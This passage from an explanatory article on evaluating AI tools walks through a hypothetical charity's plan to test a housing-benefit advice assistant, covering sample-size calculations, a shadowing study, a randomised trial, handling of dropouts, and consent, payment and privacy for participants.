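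The railway is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations may lack the skills or accurate documents the process requires. Their sample brief also has no thresholds. A railway that found recruiters overriding 2% of rankings could still not know what to do about it, like the team with the groundedness score. The brief should therefore also list which results would lead the organisation to launch, change or drop the tool.

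### A worked example: advice on welfare benefits

Suppose a charity has built an assistant that helps people claim a housing benefit, and must decide whether to put it on its website. The charity cares most about correct claims. It counts a person as having made one if they apply within six weeks and an independent adviser, who doesn't know whether they used the assistant, finds the application complete and accurate. Of the eligible people who ask the charity for help, 60% make a correct claim. The charity decides that a rise to 70% would justify the assistant's cost.

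The charity first interviews 20 people: eight who received the benefit, four who were refused, four who gave up, and four advisers and benefits officers. Several claimants might say they nearly gave up because they feared having to repay money later. The charity could then require the assistant to explain what to do when a claimant's income changes, and add a question about this fear to a survey.

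The survey shows how common each problem is. For a random sample, the number of answers needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, p is the share of people who give a certain answer, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The charity doesn't know p yet, so it uses 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 people

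If 40% of people reply, the charity has to invite 963 to get 385 replies. Inviting more people brings in enough replies, but those who reply may still differ from those who don't. The margin of error is also wider for smaller groups. If 77 of the 385 were refused the benefit, the margin for that group is about 11 percentage points.

Before anyone relies on the assistant, the charity can run a shadowing study, in which people assess a system's output without acting on it (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*). Advisers check the assistant's answers to 300 past questions while claimants continue to get advice from humans. If the advisers find no serious errors, their true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/300)). Simulated users and red-teamers can look for rarer failures.

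The charity then runs a trial with eligible people who agree to take part. It randomly assigns half of them to the assistant and half to its existing web pages, and everyone can still phone an adviser. The number needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The expected shares of correct claims are p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. So

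n = 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.1² = 352.8, or about 353 people per arm

If the charity expects to lose track of 15% of participants, it should recruit 416 per arm. Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,470 people per arm.

Even a successful trial leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. If the results were exactly 60% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from about 3 to 17 points.

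### When satisfaction rises and correct claims don't

Suppose people who used the assistant score 20 points higher on satisfaction than people who didn't, but their rate of correct claims is only 61%, compared with 60%. The charity shouldn't launch the assistant as a way to increase correct claims. It also shouldn't average the two results, because a 10.5-point average improvement would hide how little correct claims increased.

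The interval for the 1-point difference runs from about −6 to +8 points, which excludes the 10-point rise the charity wanted but not a small fall. An assistant that makes claiming quicker and less distressing may be worth launching even if it doesn't make claims more accurate, but the charity would need to have decided beforehand how large a fall in correct claims it had to rule out. If the limit was 5 points, this trial is too small to rule out a fall that large, and the charity needs more participants before it launches.

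Advisers can read a random sample of the failed claims alongside the conversations. The charity would correct the assistant's information if it had given wrong advice, rewrite its explanations if the claimant had misunderstood correct advice, and have an adviser contact the landlord if the landlord had refused to supply a document.

The charity should also compare the satisfaction of people whose claims were right with that of people whose claims were wrong. If both groups are equally satisfied, the assistant may be reassuring people who are about to lose money. The assistant could then check key facts with claimants before they apply, and pass uncertain cases to an adviser.

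### People who were refused or gave up

A pop-up survey at the end of the application would miss everyone who gave up before reaching it. The charity should therefore list participants when they are assigned to an arm and keep all of them in the results. Someone who never applies hasn't made a correct claim. Leaving such people out can reverse the result, as in this invented trial:

| | With assistant | Without |
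|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 353 | 353 |
| Gave up | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims | 202 | 225 |
| Correct, among those who applied | 80% | 72% |
| Correct, among everyone | 57% | 64% |

Among people who applied, the assistant looks better only because so many others gave up. The charity can phone or write to the people who gave up and ask why. It should also interview some people through food banks, libraries and advice lines, because people who can't use a website won't join an online trial.

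The charity should record refusals separately, because the benefits office can wrongly refuse a correct claim. It should ask people who were refused whether they understood the reason and whether they appealed, then contact them again after six months, when more appeals will have finished. If people who had been refused before make up a fifth of the trial, each arm will have about 70 of them, which is enough to reliably detect only a rise of about 21 points or more in that group. The charity can recruit more people from this group, or treat their results as a reason for further interviews.

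### Consent, pay and privacy

People who depend on benefits may feel unable to refuse a request connected with their claim. The charity should tell them in plain language what it will record, who will see the records, and that refusing to take part or leaving the trial won't affect their benefits or the help they receive. An independent ethics committee should review the plan, including the rules for stopping the trial if the assistant causes serious harm.

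Van der Maden and colleagues offered the professionals they interviewed early access to the results but no money. Not paying participants is harder to justify when they have to pay for a bus or a babysitter to attend. The charity should check that payment won't reduce people's benefits, then pay for their time and expenses whether or not they finish.

Conversations about benefits can reveal illnesses, debts or immigration status. The charity should store names separately from transcripts, set a date for deleting both, and forbid the model's supplier from training on them. The benefits office shouldn't see individual answers. If the law could force the charity to disclose something, such as an admission of fraud, interviewers have to say so before asking any questions.

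Once an adviser has recorded a participant's result, the charity should offer to help correct a wrong or missing claim, whichever arm the person was in. If waiting six weeks could cost someone money they can't recover, the adviser should step in earlier and record that the claim needed correction.
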